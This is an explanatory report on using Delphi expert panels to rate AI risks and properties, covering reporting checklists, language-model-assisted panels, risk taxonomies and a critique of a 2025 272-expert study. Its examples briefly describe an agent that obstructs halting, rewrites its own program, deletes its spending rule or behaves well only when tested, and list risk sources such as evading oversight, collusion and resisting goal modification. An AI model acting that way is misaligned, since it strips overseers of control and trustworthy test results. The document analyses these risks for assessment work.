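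The DELPHISTAR panel, which was deciding what Delphi studies should report, shrank through dropout from 91 people to 69 and then to 56. In the last round, 41 of the 56 (73%) wanted studies to report how they handle refusals and dropouts, one vote short of the 75% needed to add the item to the checklist.

### What to report

ACCORD has 35 items and covers every formal method of reaching consensus in health research. DELPHISTAR has 38 items and covers Delphi studies in the health and social sciences. Both call for studies to report how they defined consensus, what form the feedback took and how many people took part in each round. Most of the items apply to research on AI without changes, although neither guideline was designed for it.

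The lists differ on some points that matter for a study of AI properties:

| Point to report | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for choosing the consensus rule | Yes | No separate item |
| Whether the panel voted again on items that had passed | Yes | No separate item |
| Piloting of the questionnaire | Yes | Rejected by the panel |
| How the study protected anonymity | Yes | Rejected by the panel |
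| Reasons for the stopping rule | No separate item | Yes |
| How the organisers dealt with disagreement | No separate item | Yes |

Organisers can use DELPHISTAR as the main checklist and add the four points that only ACCORD covers. A completed checklist lets readers find a study's faults, but it doesn't remove them. Gattrell and colleagues stress that ACCORD is a guide to reporting, not study design.

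### Language models in Delphi studies

Organisers spend weeks summarising comments, rewriting statements and sending out another round, and experts lose interest while they wait. Researchers have therefore tried giving some of the work to language models.

The most modest use of a model is to summarise comments. A panel of 60 that gives reasons for 20 properties produces up to 1,200 comments per round, which a model can group in minutes. Judging whether the summary is fair is harder. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations? (2025)*, which evaluated 18 models at summarising public opinion, notes that people's judgments of such summaries are highly subjective. The organisers could check that every minority reason in the original comments appears in the summary, since the panel can't respond to an argument it never sees.

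A model can also rewrite statements that fail to reach agreement. In *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 50 panellists into two groups of 25. Both groups rated the same 28 statements about RNA-based medicines, with a 75% cut-off for agreement. Human reviewers rewrote one group's failed statements. For the other group, an AI system searched the comments for references, summarised the supporting documents and drafted new wording, which two researchers checked.

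| | Passed in round 1 | Passed in round 2 | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human revision | 20 of 28 (71.4%) | 26 of 28 (92.9%) | 6 |
| AI-assisted revision | 13 of 28 (46.4%) | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 11 |

The AI-assisted group gained more statements, but it also started with more failed ones. The human reviewers gained six of a possible eight (75%) and the AI system 11 of a possible 15 (73%), so the two performed about equally well. In the first round, before anyone had revised anything, one panel accepted 20 statements and the other accepted 13. Both had seen identical statements, so dividing 50 people at random was enough to produce this striking difference.

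The experiment had no control group that re-rated the failed statements unchanged. Some of them would probably have passed anyway, because unusually low scores tend to rise on a second rating and people's ratings converge. Nello and colleagues did not measure time or cost, so their claim that the system substantially reduces manual work is plausible but untested. A higher pass rate also doesn't mean the statements improved. For example, changing "can modify its own code" to "can in some cases affect its own operation" would get more agreement but give an assessor less information.

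The most ambitious use of language models is to replace the experts. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026) did this in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, which repeated an earlier study where 24 experts answered 180 questions about AI in pathology. They put each question five times to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3, at three settings of "temperature", which controls how much a model's answers vary. The human experts had reached agreement on 78.3% of the questions, while the models "agreed" on between 83.3% and 100%.

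These figures aren't comparable, because the human figure measures agreement among 24 people with different experience, while each model figure measures how consistently one model repeats itself. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Llama 3 reached 100% agreement at that setting, yet its ratings differed significantly from the experts' on 46.1% of the questions. At higher temperatures, the models differed significantly from the experts less often, perhaps partly because more varied answers make a difference harder to detect. The models never saw feedback or revised an answer, and their training data may have included the original study. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that more agreement among a model's answers isn't evidence that the answers are more valid. Today's models are much more capable than these three, but five answers from one model would still not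 be five independent opinions.

Speed and Metwally used a model alongside experts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer the questions from six published sources of expert consensus, using only evidence that was public at the time, and it reproduced 95% of the conclusions. They also gave the model and six clinicians the same 20 questions about insomnia, and its answers went in the same direction as theirs on 95% of them. This is better evidence than repeated answers from one model, because it compares the model with people. But the model may have known some of the published conclusions from its training, despite being told to use only older sources. Agreement on insomnia, a well-studied subject, is also weak evidence that the model would agree with experts on questions that have been studied less. The researchers found that the model's answers lacked practical experience. When they later applied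 the method to fitness training, they used panels of six senior experts and a single round, so the experts had no chance to revise their answers after feedback.

Some studies have no human panellists. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution (2025)* describes a panel of models that stopped after a set number of rounds whether or not they agreed. In *Scalable Delphi (2026)*, models act as both panel and mediator to estimate risks. Forecasting is a fairer test of such panels, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Nello and colleagues describe an all-model panel, DeLLMphi, that closed about a quarter of the accuracy gap between members of the public and the best human forecasters.

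Nobody can score ratings of AI properties in this way yet. A model's answers about self-modification also come largely from published text, and the organisers probably found the candidate list there too, so treating the model as another expert would count the same literature twice. The reasons in its answers could still be useful in the first round if the organisers label them as model-generated and leave its ratings out of the count.

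## Sorting properties into categories

A Delphi study produces a list of properties with a score for each. Sorting the properties into categories makes it easier to see which dangers are missing from the list, which entries overlap, and who should check each property.

An empty or nearly empty category points to a gap. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) compared 74 published frameworks of AI risk with a set of 24 categories. The average framework covered eight categories, and the range was one to 20. Someone who read only one framework could not easily have noticed what it left out.

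Categories also help organisers find entries that mean the same thing, and entries that share a name but mean different things. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which some authors use to mean that a model doesn't leak personal details from its training data, and others use to mean freedom from government surveillance. Overlap matters most when someone adds up scores. If four of a list's ten properties concern control over an AI agent and only one concerns customers' data, control will probably get the higher total even if the experts think failures in the two areas are equally dangerous.

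Finally, categories make it easier to divide up the work among evaluators with different skills.

### Four ways to divide a list

Organisers can sort properties such as "obstructs halting" by where the cause lies, by kind of property, by the stage of the system's life at which they arise, or by the type of harm.

If an agent fails to stop when told to, the cause could lie in the model, if its training rewarded finishing tasks regardless of the consequences, or in the program around the model, if that program queues stop commands behind other messages. An assessor who sorts properties by cause knows whether to ask the model's developer or the agent's builder for a fix. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used roughly this principle in 2019 when they separated internal characteristics from those involving the environment.

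Obstruction can be classified by kind, life-cycle stage or type of harm. Its kind is propensity. It may arise in the training stage and return with any later update, so the assessor should check for it again after each update. Its type of harm is loss of control, a category that also includes very different properties, such as the lack of an off switch.

A scheme that mixes these principles is confusing because one property could belong in "capabilities", "problems from training" and "financial harms" at once. Slattery and colleagues found that published frameworks described either causes or harms, and that entries from one kind of framework often didn't fit the categories of the other, so they built two separate taxonomies.

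### The same eight properties, sorted twice

The table below sorts eight properties of an agent that writes software and makes purchases, by kind and by the main type of harm:

| Property | Kind | Main harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can write working changes to its own program | Capability | People lose control of the agent |
| Can find security flaws in other companies' software | Capability | Outsiders suffer |
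| Obstructs halting | Propensity | People lose control of the agent |
| States falsehoods as fact | Propensity | The company loses money |
| Has write access to its own program files | Affordance | People lose control of the agent |
| Can pay from the company's account | Affordance | The company loses money |
| Carry-over between jobs | Affordance | Outsiders suffer, if one client's data turns up in another's work |
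| Operator can halt it | None of the three | People lose control of the agent, if the property is missing |

Sorting by kind produces a work plan. One person can check the three affordances in an afternoon while others test the two capabilities and two propensities. "Operator can halt it" doesn't fit because it describes what people can do to the agent, so the scheme needs a fourth category. Neither capability covers whether the agent can tell when someone is testing it, which is a gap because an agent that can tell might behave well only during tests.

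Sorting properties by harm shows which ones interact. Four of the eight properties concern control, and each is of a different kind. For instance, if the assessor finds that the program files are read-only, the agent's skill at rewriting them matters less, and the assessor can spend the time on something else.

The harm column depends more on judgement than the other column does. A false statement could cost the company money if the agent orders a part that doesn't fit, or injure a customer who follows the agent's advice.

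### Building categories from the literature

Saeri and colleagues took the items for their panel from the AI Risk Repository. Slattery and colleagues had sorted the repository's 1,725 risks by harm, starting from an existing taxonomy of six areas written for language models. They tried to place each risk in it and changed the categories when risks didn't fit. The risks that most often didn't fit were failures of the AI system itself, security attacks, and poor governance or reckless competition between developers. After several revisions, the team had seven domains and 24 subdomains.

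Most of the domains describe effects on people and society, such as discrimination or misinformation. The domain "AI system safety, failures & limitations" concerns the system itself. Its six subdomains are:

- AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values
- AI possessing dangerous capabilities
- Lack of capability or robustness
- Lack of transparency or interpretability
- AI welfare and rights
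- Multi-agent risks

A subdomain on security vulnerabilities, in the privacy and security domain, also concerns the system. The six entries on the list also differ in type. Lack of transparency is close to being a property, while "AI welfare and rights" is mainly about harm to AI systems rather than harm from them.

The team also classified the risks by whether a human or an AI system causes them, whether they are caused on purpose, and whether they arise before or after deployment. The frameworks attributed 42% of the risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with the rest unclear or due to both. They placed 62% of the risks after deployment and 13% before it. These figures count how often authors have described a risk, so they can't show whether development is safer than deployment or whether authors have neglected its risks.

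One person placed each risk in a category and discussed it with the team when necessary. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether independent users would sort new risks the same way.

*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023), a guideline for trustworthy AI in healthcare, also took its categories from the literature. The work took 24 months and eventually involved 117 experts from 50 countries. The organisers collected the requirements that authors often call essential and grouped them by theme into six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. They ordered the principles so that the initials spell FUTURE.

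The modified Delphi process that followed had seven rounds, mainly on recommendations under each principle. In the second round, the organisers also asked the panel, then 72 members, whether the six principles were adequate. Most thought they were, but some suggested a "General" category for broader issues such as data privacy, social questions and regulation.

The leftover category, "General", has seven of the 30 final recommendations, more than any of the six principles. This suggests that the principles don't divide the subject very well, even though the panel largely approved of them. Safety is also hard to find because, although the organisers had grouped it under robustness, the recommendation to evaluate clinical safety is under usability and the one on data security is under "General".

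### Writing categories in a working group

The European Defence Agency has published an annex of properties that make AI trustworthy for military use, the TAID Working Group's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025). It has 45 numbered properties in five groups:

| Group | Properties | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System engineering and software | 19 | Controllability, robustness, explainability |
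| Security | 3 | Confidentiality, data integrity, availability |
| Safety | 4 | Autonomy, self-protection, certification, sovereignty |
| AI development | 8 | Data completeness, bias |
| Model engineering and development | 11 | Accuracy, predictability |

The TAID Working Group describes what belongs in the software group but gives no comparable rule for the others. Some properties are in surprising groups. Controllability, which lets a person intervene in the system, and governability, which includes being able to switch it off, are both in the software group, so an assessor who read only the safety group would miss them. The safety group includes sovereignty, however, which concerns the independence of EU member states.

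The grouping reveals a gap in measurement. The working group suggests how to measure 17 of the 19 software properties but none of the four safety properties.

The EU's voluntary code for AI developers sorts by kind of property. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list 37 "sources of systemic risks", meaning factors that could lead to large-scale harm from such models. They use three headings:

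| Heading | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model capabilities | 14 | Offensive cyber capabilities; long-horizon planning; evading human oversight |
| Model propensities | 10 | Hallucination; discriminatory bias; "colluding" with other AI systems |
| Model affordances and other systemic risk sources | 13 | Access to tools; level of human oversight; number of users |

This scheme often separates skill from permission. It classifies the abilities to use tools and operate autonomously as capabilities, and classifies access to tools and the amount of autonomy people allow the model as affordances.

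Properties such as "operator can halt it" fit under the heading that ends in "other systemic risk sources", but that heading also includes the motivation of attackers, the security of the company's infrastructure and the number of users. The number of users would probably not qualify as a candidate property under the 2019 rule, which requires an intrinsic cause of safety. It belongs in the code because Samwald and colleagues treat systemic risk as something that can grow with a model's reach.

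Independent experts wrote the code. The European Commission's AI Office appointed them as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups, and nine of them led the chapter on safety and security. According to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. AI companies, industry bodies, academics and civil society organisations took part. The experts published three drafts before the final version of July 2025.

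Participants could comment at meetings or in writing, and model developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports 354 written submissions on the first draft and mentions polls at the meetings.

This process was closer to a public consultation than to a Delphi study. Participants commented on drafts, and the chairs decided what to change. The list therefore contains the entries that a few experts kept after hearing a lot of criticism, but it doesn't show what share of the participants considered each one important.

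### A procedure for sorting

Organisers who want other people to be able to repeat their sorting can follow four steps:

1. **Write a rule for each category.** For example, a property is a capability if an assessor would check it by scoring the agent's best attempt at a task, and a propensity if the assessor would count how often the agent does something over many runs.
2. **Have two people sort the properties independently.** These coders should use only the written rules and definitions. At least one should have had no part in writing the rules, because authors already know what they meant.
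3. **Calculate how well the coders agree**, allowing for chance.
4. **Repair the rules** where the coders disagree, and test the new rules.

The usual statistic for two coders is Cohen's kappa. It compares the agreement that the organisers observe with the agreement they would expect if each coder had assigned categories at random, while using each category as often as before:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

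Suppose two coders sort 50 properties into capabilities and propensities:

| | Coder B: capability | Coder B: propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Coder A: capability | 20 | 5 |
| Coder A: propensity | 5 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 40 of the 50 properties, so observed agreement is 0.8. Each coder used each category half the time. By chance, both would choose "capability" for a quarter of the properties (0.5 × 0.5) and "propensity" for another quarter, so expected agreement is 0.5.

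kappa = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6

Kappa is 1 when coders agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. A value of 0.6 means the coders got 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 50 properties, the margin of error is about 0.2.

The same 40 agreements can give a very different kappa if one category is much larger. Suppose each coder calls 45 of the 50 properties capabilities and the other five propensities. All 40 agreements are then on capabilities. Expected agreement is (0.9 × 0.9) + (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.82, so kappa is about −0.1, which means the coders agreed slightly less often than expected by chance.

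The percentage of agreement alone can mislead. When two members of the AI Risk Repository team practised choosing which articles to include, they agreed on 21 out of 23, or 91%. If both had rejected nearly all the articles, that figure would be weak evidence that they could agree on which ones were relevant.

The individual disagreements show the organisers what to fix. If the coders understood an item such as "modifies its own code" in two ways, the organisers should split it. If the coders keep confusing the same two categories, the organisers can redefine the boundary between them or merge them. They should then test the new rules on properties the coders haven't sorted, because people remember their earlier answers and the discussion that followed.

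New research can also require changes to the categories. The law firm Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* describes an update that added the subdomain on multi-agent risks. Organisers who add a category should recheck the properties they have already sorted, since some may belong in the new one.

### Properties that are hard to place

Some properties fit two categories even when the rules are clear. The first draft of the European code, which experts wrote, listed scalability as a capability and the ability to handle text, images and sound as an affordance. The final version swaps them. Both choices are defensible, because how far a model can scale depends on both its design and the computing power its owner provides.

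*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* allows an item in its catalogue to belong to several categories. It describes the categories as an aid to searching and leaves readers to choose a taxonomy. This works for looking things up, but an item in two categories would count twice in any total. Slattery and colleagues put each risk in the single most relevant subdomain, although they accept that many risks span several. For a list of properties, the organisers could give each property one main category for counting and add a cross-reference from any other category that fits.

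Other properties exist only in combination. The European code includes "colluding" among its model propensities, but no agent can collude on its own, so an assessor has to run at least two agents together to observe it. Samwald and colleagues allow for this by defining a risk source as a factor that might give rise to risk alone or with other factors. The organisers could sort the individual parts as usual and keep a separate list of combinations with the parts of each. For example, the entry for "can rewrite its own rules" would list the skill of changing the program and write access to the files.

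Categories also differ in breadth. If an assessor gave equal time to each of the Defence Agency's groups, the three security properties would get as much attention as the 19 software properties. Respondents may rate a broad category, such as "AI possessing dangerous capabilities", by the worst thing in it. That category also overlaps with the separate risk of cyberattacks and weapons. It is safer to have the panel rate individual properties and use the categories only to organise the results.

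There may also be categories that nobody on the panel knows well. Only 7% of the frameworks in the AI Risk Repository covered multi-agent risks, and 3% covered AI welfare, so a panel drawn from authors in the field might include very few people who have studied either.

The FUTURE-AI process suggests that a panel's make-up affects which categories it proposes. Eighteen experts, including clinicians, data scientists and engineers, drafted the first recommendations under the six principles. The suggestion to add a category for privacy, social questions and regulation came after the organisers recruited ethicists, lawyers and social scientists. The new members knew these subjects, though they may not have made the suggestion themselves.

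If a category has too few informed respondents, the organisers can recruit specialists for it. If they can't find any, they should publish "too few informed answers" instead of a score. This gives assessors a reason to ask someone, when they might reasonably have moved on after seeing 3 out of 5.

### Interactions between properties

A tidy taxonomy can hide the ways in which properties interact. Suppose experts estimate how many of 1,000 companies would suffer a large loss in a year with four versions of an agent:

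| | Program files are read-only | Agent can write to its program files |
|---|---|---|
| Agent can't write working changes to its program | 10 | 11 |
| Agent can write working changes to its program | 10 | 40 |

An expert who rates the skill while imagining read-only files will see no effect, and one who rates the access while imagining an unskilled agent will see one extra loss. Both properties might get low scores and drop off the list, although together they cause 30 extra losses. Sorting makes this more likely because it sends the skill to people who test capabilities and the access to people who read settings. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their repository doesn't capture interactions between risks, and that blaming either a human or an AI system is a simplification, since many risks come from the two acting together.

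But assessors need parts they can examine separately, because twenty properties form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far too many to test in two weeks. Examining parts separately also makes repairs easier. In the example, making the files read-only prevents all 30 extra losses without changing the model. If an assessor tested only the whole agent and found that it had deleted its spending rule, the company would still have to work out which part to change.

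This is a good argument for checking properties separately, but not for ignoring combinations when rating them. Samwald and colleagues ask developers to consider properties both separately and in combination. Developers use the list of sources to identify risks, then write scenarios and model the paths by which harm could occur. The entry on loss of control, for instance, includes self-replication, deception and resistance to goal modification among its possible sources. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a similar framework by Chin, which classifies catastrophic risks by seven attributes and also models the pathways to them.

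A Delphi panel could do something similar in its last two rounds. After the organisers have sorted the properties, each respondent would name up to three combinations of properties that seem much more dangerous together than separately. The organisers would then ask the whole panel to give the four estimates in the table above for each of the most frequently named pairs: neither property, each one alone, and both together. Five pairs would require 20 estimates from each respondent, compared with 760 for all 190 pairs.

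## A full example: the 272-expert panel of 2025

Saeri and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. Their 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, not properties of AI systems. Most of the 24 concern what people do with AI, such as developing weapons, or what happens to society, such as rising inequality. Multi-agent risks come from interactions between systems. Only a few describe an AI system itself: dangerous capabilities, misalignment (acting against the goals of its designers or users), opacity, lack of robustness and weak security.

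The study still shows what a large panel on properties would involve, and readers can check most of it because the team published its definitions, scale, data and many of the experts' comments.

### Who took part

The organisers recruited in four ways. They emailed people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional referrals, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track only the first two channels, through which they invited 826 people and received 163 completed surveys (20%). The other 109 panellists, about 40% of the panel, presumably came through the other two channels, for which the response rate is unknown.

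Panelists needed either at least two years in a relevant role, such as one at an AI laboratory, think tank or government agency, or at least three substantive research contributions on AI risk or governance. All but three of the 272 had the experience, and all but 41 had the research contributions.

Of the 211 panellists who gave their region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only 17 people were from Asia. Nine panellists worked at a frontier AI company. Over the three rounds, 58 of the 272 panellists dropped out, leaving 214 (79%), which is about normal for a Delphi study.

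Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew, about eight of the 24 on average. Environmental harm had the fewest raters (34) and opacity the most (163). The risks that describe the system had relatively many raters, more than 100 each.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the design but did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. Two of its staff are among the paper's 188 authors, many of whom also sat on the panel.

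### Dividing 100 points

For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm to show how likely each was by 2030 under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no new safeguards against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The organisers kept the second description short because a specific figure, such as a share of GDP, might have swayed the answers. The organisers acknowledge that different experts probably imagined different policies.

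The scale covered ten areas of harm. Three of them looked like this:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
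| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

If a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that applied, according to the instructions published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study. A risk that killed nobody but cost $200 billion would therefore count as catastrophic.

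Six experts tested the questionnaire while thinking aloud. In that version, a catastrophic financial loss began at $10 billion, which the testers considered too low. Some damage, such as that from cybercrime, already exceeds $10 billion a year. The organisers raised the threshold to $100 billion but kept $10 billion as the upper limit of "severe", so losses between the two figures have no level. Losses of $10 billion a year, for example, would total $50 billion over the five years and fall into this gap. The organisers knew about the gap but decided that adding a sixth level would demand too much of respondents.

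Adding up losses also raises the question of whether to count those that would have happened without AI. Suppose AI plays some part in crimes that cost $20 billion a year. The total reaches $100 billion in five years, but much of the crime might have happened anyway. One panellist asked whether the scale measured "absolute harm" or a "causal contrast with some non-AI status quo". Experts who agreed about the facts could still give very different scores, depending on how they answered.

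In the second and third rounds, the panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings and could revise their own. They also saw an AI-written summary of other people's comments, with the full comments below it, without names. The third-round feedback on misalignment had 12 comments. According to the summary, some experts expected sustained cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, while others thought AI had no goals of its own. By reading the full comments, a panellist could notice if the summary left out an argument.

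The organisers pre-filled each person's earlier answers to save effort, which also made it easier to keep an answer than to change it. The paper reports the final estimates but gives little detail on how far they moved between rounds, so it is hard to tell what effect the feedback had.

Besides the severity of each risk, the experts rated how vulnerable seven types of actor, such as AI developers and users, were to it, how responsible each type was for dealing with it, and how vulnerable 14 industries were. In all, that comes to 38 numbers per risk, or about 320 for someone who rated eight or nine risks.

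### What the panel estimated

Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Likelihood of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | About 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | About 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | About 7% |
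| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | About 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

The likelihoods are averages of the experts' answers. The researchers calculated the intervals by repeatedly drawing new samples from those answers and recalculating the average. The intervals therefore show how much the average might vary with another set of similar experts, but not how far the experts as a group might be from the truth. The intervals for the top few risks overlap too much to tell which risk ranks first.

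The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks an average likelihood of catastrophe of at least 10% under business as usual. For some of the 18, the interval around that average includes values below 10%, and for false information it extends below 9%.

For the risks that concern AI systems themselves, the estimates with mitigations were:

| Risk | Raters | Likelihood of catastrophe with mitigations |
|---|---|---|
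| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | About 12% |
| Misalignment | 125 | About 9% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 127 | 5–10% |
| Opacity | 163 | 5–10% |
| Multi-agent risks | 109 | 5–10% |
| Security vulnerabilities | 103 | 5–10% |

The figure for misalignment had fallen by eight percentage points, so it was about 17% under business as usual. That is higher than the 12.8% for false information, yet false information is in the top five and misalignment isn't. The reason is that the researchers ranked the risks by mean severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation, which multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. If an expert puts 20 points on negligible, 30 on minor, 30 on substantial, 15 on severe and 5 on catastrophic, the score is:

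(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

This scoring treats every step on the scale as equal, although the financial limits mostly rise a hundredfold from one level to the next. An expert who is certain of substantial harm gives a score of 3, and so does one who expects either negligible harm or a catastrophe with equal probability. An assessor who mainly wants to prevent catastrophes should use the likelihoods instead, which would rank misalignment above false information.

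Mitigations lowered the mean severity of every risk by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The likelihood of catastrophe fell most for risks that had started high, and Saeri and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Experts may think these risks are easier to reduce, they may have had in mind work already under way, or the figures may have had further to fall. Comparing proportional falls helps a little to account for the different starting points. The likelihood of catastrophe from competition between developers or states fell by more than half, while the likelihoods for dangerous capabilities and misalignment fell by slightly less than half. The panel may therefore have seen competition as easier to reduce, but this is tentative because nobody specified what the mitigations were.

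### From belief to headline

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw about a 20% chance that, within five years, AI would become able to produce dangerous weapons or do harm "that could kill millions". As the article mentions further down, the panel's definition of catastrophe also included a $100 billion loss with no deaths. The published averages don't show how much of the 21.5% concerned deaths and how much concerned money, surveillance or the collapse of democracy. Axios also said the five risks stood out for their higher probabilities, which the figure for misalignment contradicts.

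MIT's publicity went further than the paper in places. Its business school, MIT Sloan, announced that catastrophic risks from AI were "far above standard tolerability thresholds". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. The paper makes a similar argument and supports it with guidelines from two US agencies that manage dams. But in a footnote, Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The footnote is the better guide, because engineers can estimate a dam's chance of failure from measurements of that dam and records of others, and the panel had little comparable evidence for AI.

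The mean of 21.5% could also come from a split panel. If 20 out of 100 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 80% and the other 80 put it at 7%, the mean would be 21.6%. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions differed most at the catastrophic end, so a reader needs to see the spread of answers as well as the mean.

Even with mitigations, the panel gave each of the 24 risks an average likelihood of catastrophe of at least 5%. This may partly reflect the format, since people who see five boxes may put a few points in each to be safe. One panellist who considered a catastrophe from toxic content unlikely still kept "a small tail risk". Such answers are reasonable individually, but together they can keep the panel's average for every risk above a minimum level.

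Readers also cannot combine the 18 figures into an overall chance of catastrophe. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The paper warns against this inference because the panel did not estimate a joint probability and the risks are probably correlated. The same event could also be counted several times. For example, an engineered virus released by people using a hastily launched model would fall under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competition.

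### Where the panel agreed

Saeri and colleagues applied a consensus rule to vulnerability and responsibility. They didn't apply one to severity because each answer was a spread of probabilities, which they considered unsuitable for such rules. The severity figures, the study's best known, are therefore averages that did not require the panel to agree. The experts disagreed most about risks with no historical record to draw on. The researchers' examples include dangerous capabilities and misalignment, the two risks that would most interest someone assessing AI systems.

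When rating vulnerability, the panel generally agreed about extreme cases. Each combination of an actor and a risk received a median rating from 1 to 5. The experts reached consensus on 81% of the combinations with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable"), compared with 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). They rated users and members of the public as most vulnerable to nearly every risk, and companies that provide computing power or data as least vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies.

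The difference between 81% and 14% may be partly due to arithmetic. Because 5 is the top of the scale, a median of 5 requires at least about half of the raters to choose it, while a median of 3 can occur when few raters choose 3 and the rest are spread above and below it.

The paper also defines consensus in three different ways. In the results, it means that at least 90% of ratings are within one point of the median. The methods section adds that more than 60% must be exactly on the median, while the supplement gives 50% for that second threshold. Suppose 100 experts give an item 40 fives, 55 fours and 5 threes. The median is 4 and every rating is within one point of it, but only 55% are exactly on it. The item meets the definitions in the results and the supplement but not the one in the methods section. If the researchers used a looser rule to calculate the 81% and 14%, as their figure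 captions suggest, both percentages could be lower under the strictest one.

Saeri and colleagues think the two kinds of disagreement have different causes. Who is exposed to a risk is largely a question of fact that better evidence could settle, but who should be responsible depends partly on value judgements, such as how much blame a company deserves if it only rented out the computers. The responsibility question also combined who ought to act, who is able to act and whose failure to act would cause the harm, and the researchers acknowledge that one rating can't separate these.

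### Objections and replies

Saeri and colleagues concede that a survey on AI risk is likely to attract people who worry about it, and theirs let participants nominate themselves. They also concede that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting, and that in earlier research specialists gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters did. They defend using experts because comparing 24 technical risks, they argue, takes knowledge that general forecasters lack.

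The paper also describes the panel's estimates as consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This is weak support, since even 21.5% and 2.2% are within an order of magnitude of each other. Estimates from forecasting tournaments range from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths instead of one million. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the panel was wrong either.

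If every expert exaggerated to the same degree, the percentages would be too high but the ranking would not change. But the experts rated only their own fields, so each risk had a different set of raters. The 34 people who rated environmental harm may be more or less worried about it than the 120 who rated dangerous capabilities are about theirs. With mitigations, both risks came out at about 12%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem of different raters and suggest reweighting the sample in future work. Reweighting by region or employer would not remove the problem, because nobody outside a field rated its severity.

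The top two risks also overlap. The researchers put harm under "weapons and cyberattacks" if it requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and under "dangerous capabilities" if it could equally come from misuse, misalignment or accident. They admit that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly fits both. They write in the supplement that the 24 categories were meant to be mutually exclusive, but in a footnote to the paper they write that the people who built the categories did not treat them that way. The top two places could therefore largely reflect one fear that the panel rated twice.

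The levels of harm are not equivalent across columns. Saeri and colleagues note that authoritarian lock-in might be closer to 100 million deaths than to the one million beside it. Money and lives are also hard to reconcile. If a $100 billion loss were as bad as a million deaths, each death would be equivalent to losing $100,000. The researchers reply that some imprecision is unavoidable when one scale covers 24 risks, and that fixing it would take a separate Delphi study on the scale alone. That is fair, but the instruction to use the highest level makes the problem worse, because the score then depends on the column whose threshold is easiest to reach.

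AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems themselves could suffer harm, fitted the scale worst. None of the ten areas covered it, so the organisers asked its 48 raters to adapt the column on human and civil rights. Several raters said that their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of the main charts, published them in the supplement and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgment that the subject is unimportant. This was sensible, but the claim that all 24 risks exceed 5% still includes AI welfare.

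### Severity and concern

One question went to the whole panel. Everyone saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that concerned them most over the next five years. If people had picked three at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The leaders were:

| Risk | Share of experts choosing it |
|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% |
| Power centralisation | 23.5% |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% |
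| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% |

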